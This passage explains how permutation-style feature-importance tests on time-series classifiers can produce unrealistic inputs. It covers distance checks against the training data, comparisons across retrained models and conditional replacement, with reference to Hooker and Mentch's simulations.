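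We can also measure the Euclidean distance from each altered series to its nearest training series, and compare it with the same distance for unaltered test series. Suppose nearly all unaltered test series lie within 30 beats of a training series, and the training series nearest to our altered ones is a steady 60, 60, 60, 60, 60. The series 80, 80, 80, 80, −20 is 89 away, so it fails the test. But 65, 65, 65, 65, 40 is only 22 away and passes, although its sudden drop never occurs at that level in the training data. A distance that gives more weight to shape would flag this series, but the tester has to choose the weight. In graded replacement, the same measurement shows at which step the series leave the range of the data.

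Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks, which suggests another check. We could train several copies of the classifier from different random starting points and compare their outputs. If they agree on the original series but not on the altered ones, the training data probably don't determine the answer for the altered series. This check requires the training data and several times the computing power. Agreement on the altered series isn't conclusive, because models of the same kind may extrapolate in the same wrong way. For example, the average of 100 random forests still responded to the irrelevant feature.

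We could avoid unrealistic inputs by drawing replacement values conditional on the other features, or by retraining the model without the feature. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, these methods ranked the features in the same order of importance. They also gave correlated features less importance, because the model could partly make up for losing one by using the other. Similarly, a model retrained on z-normalised series can use other features in place of the mean and variance.
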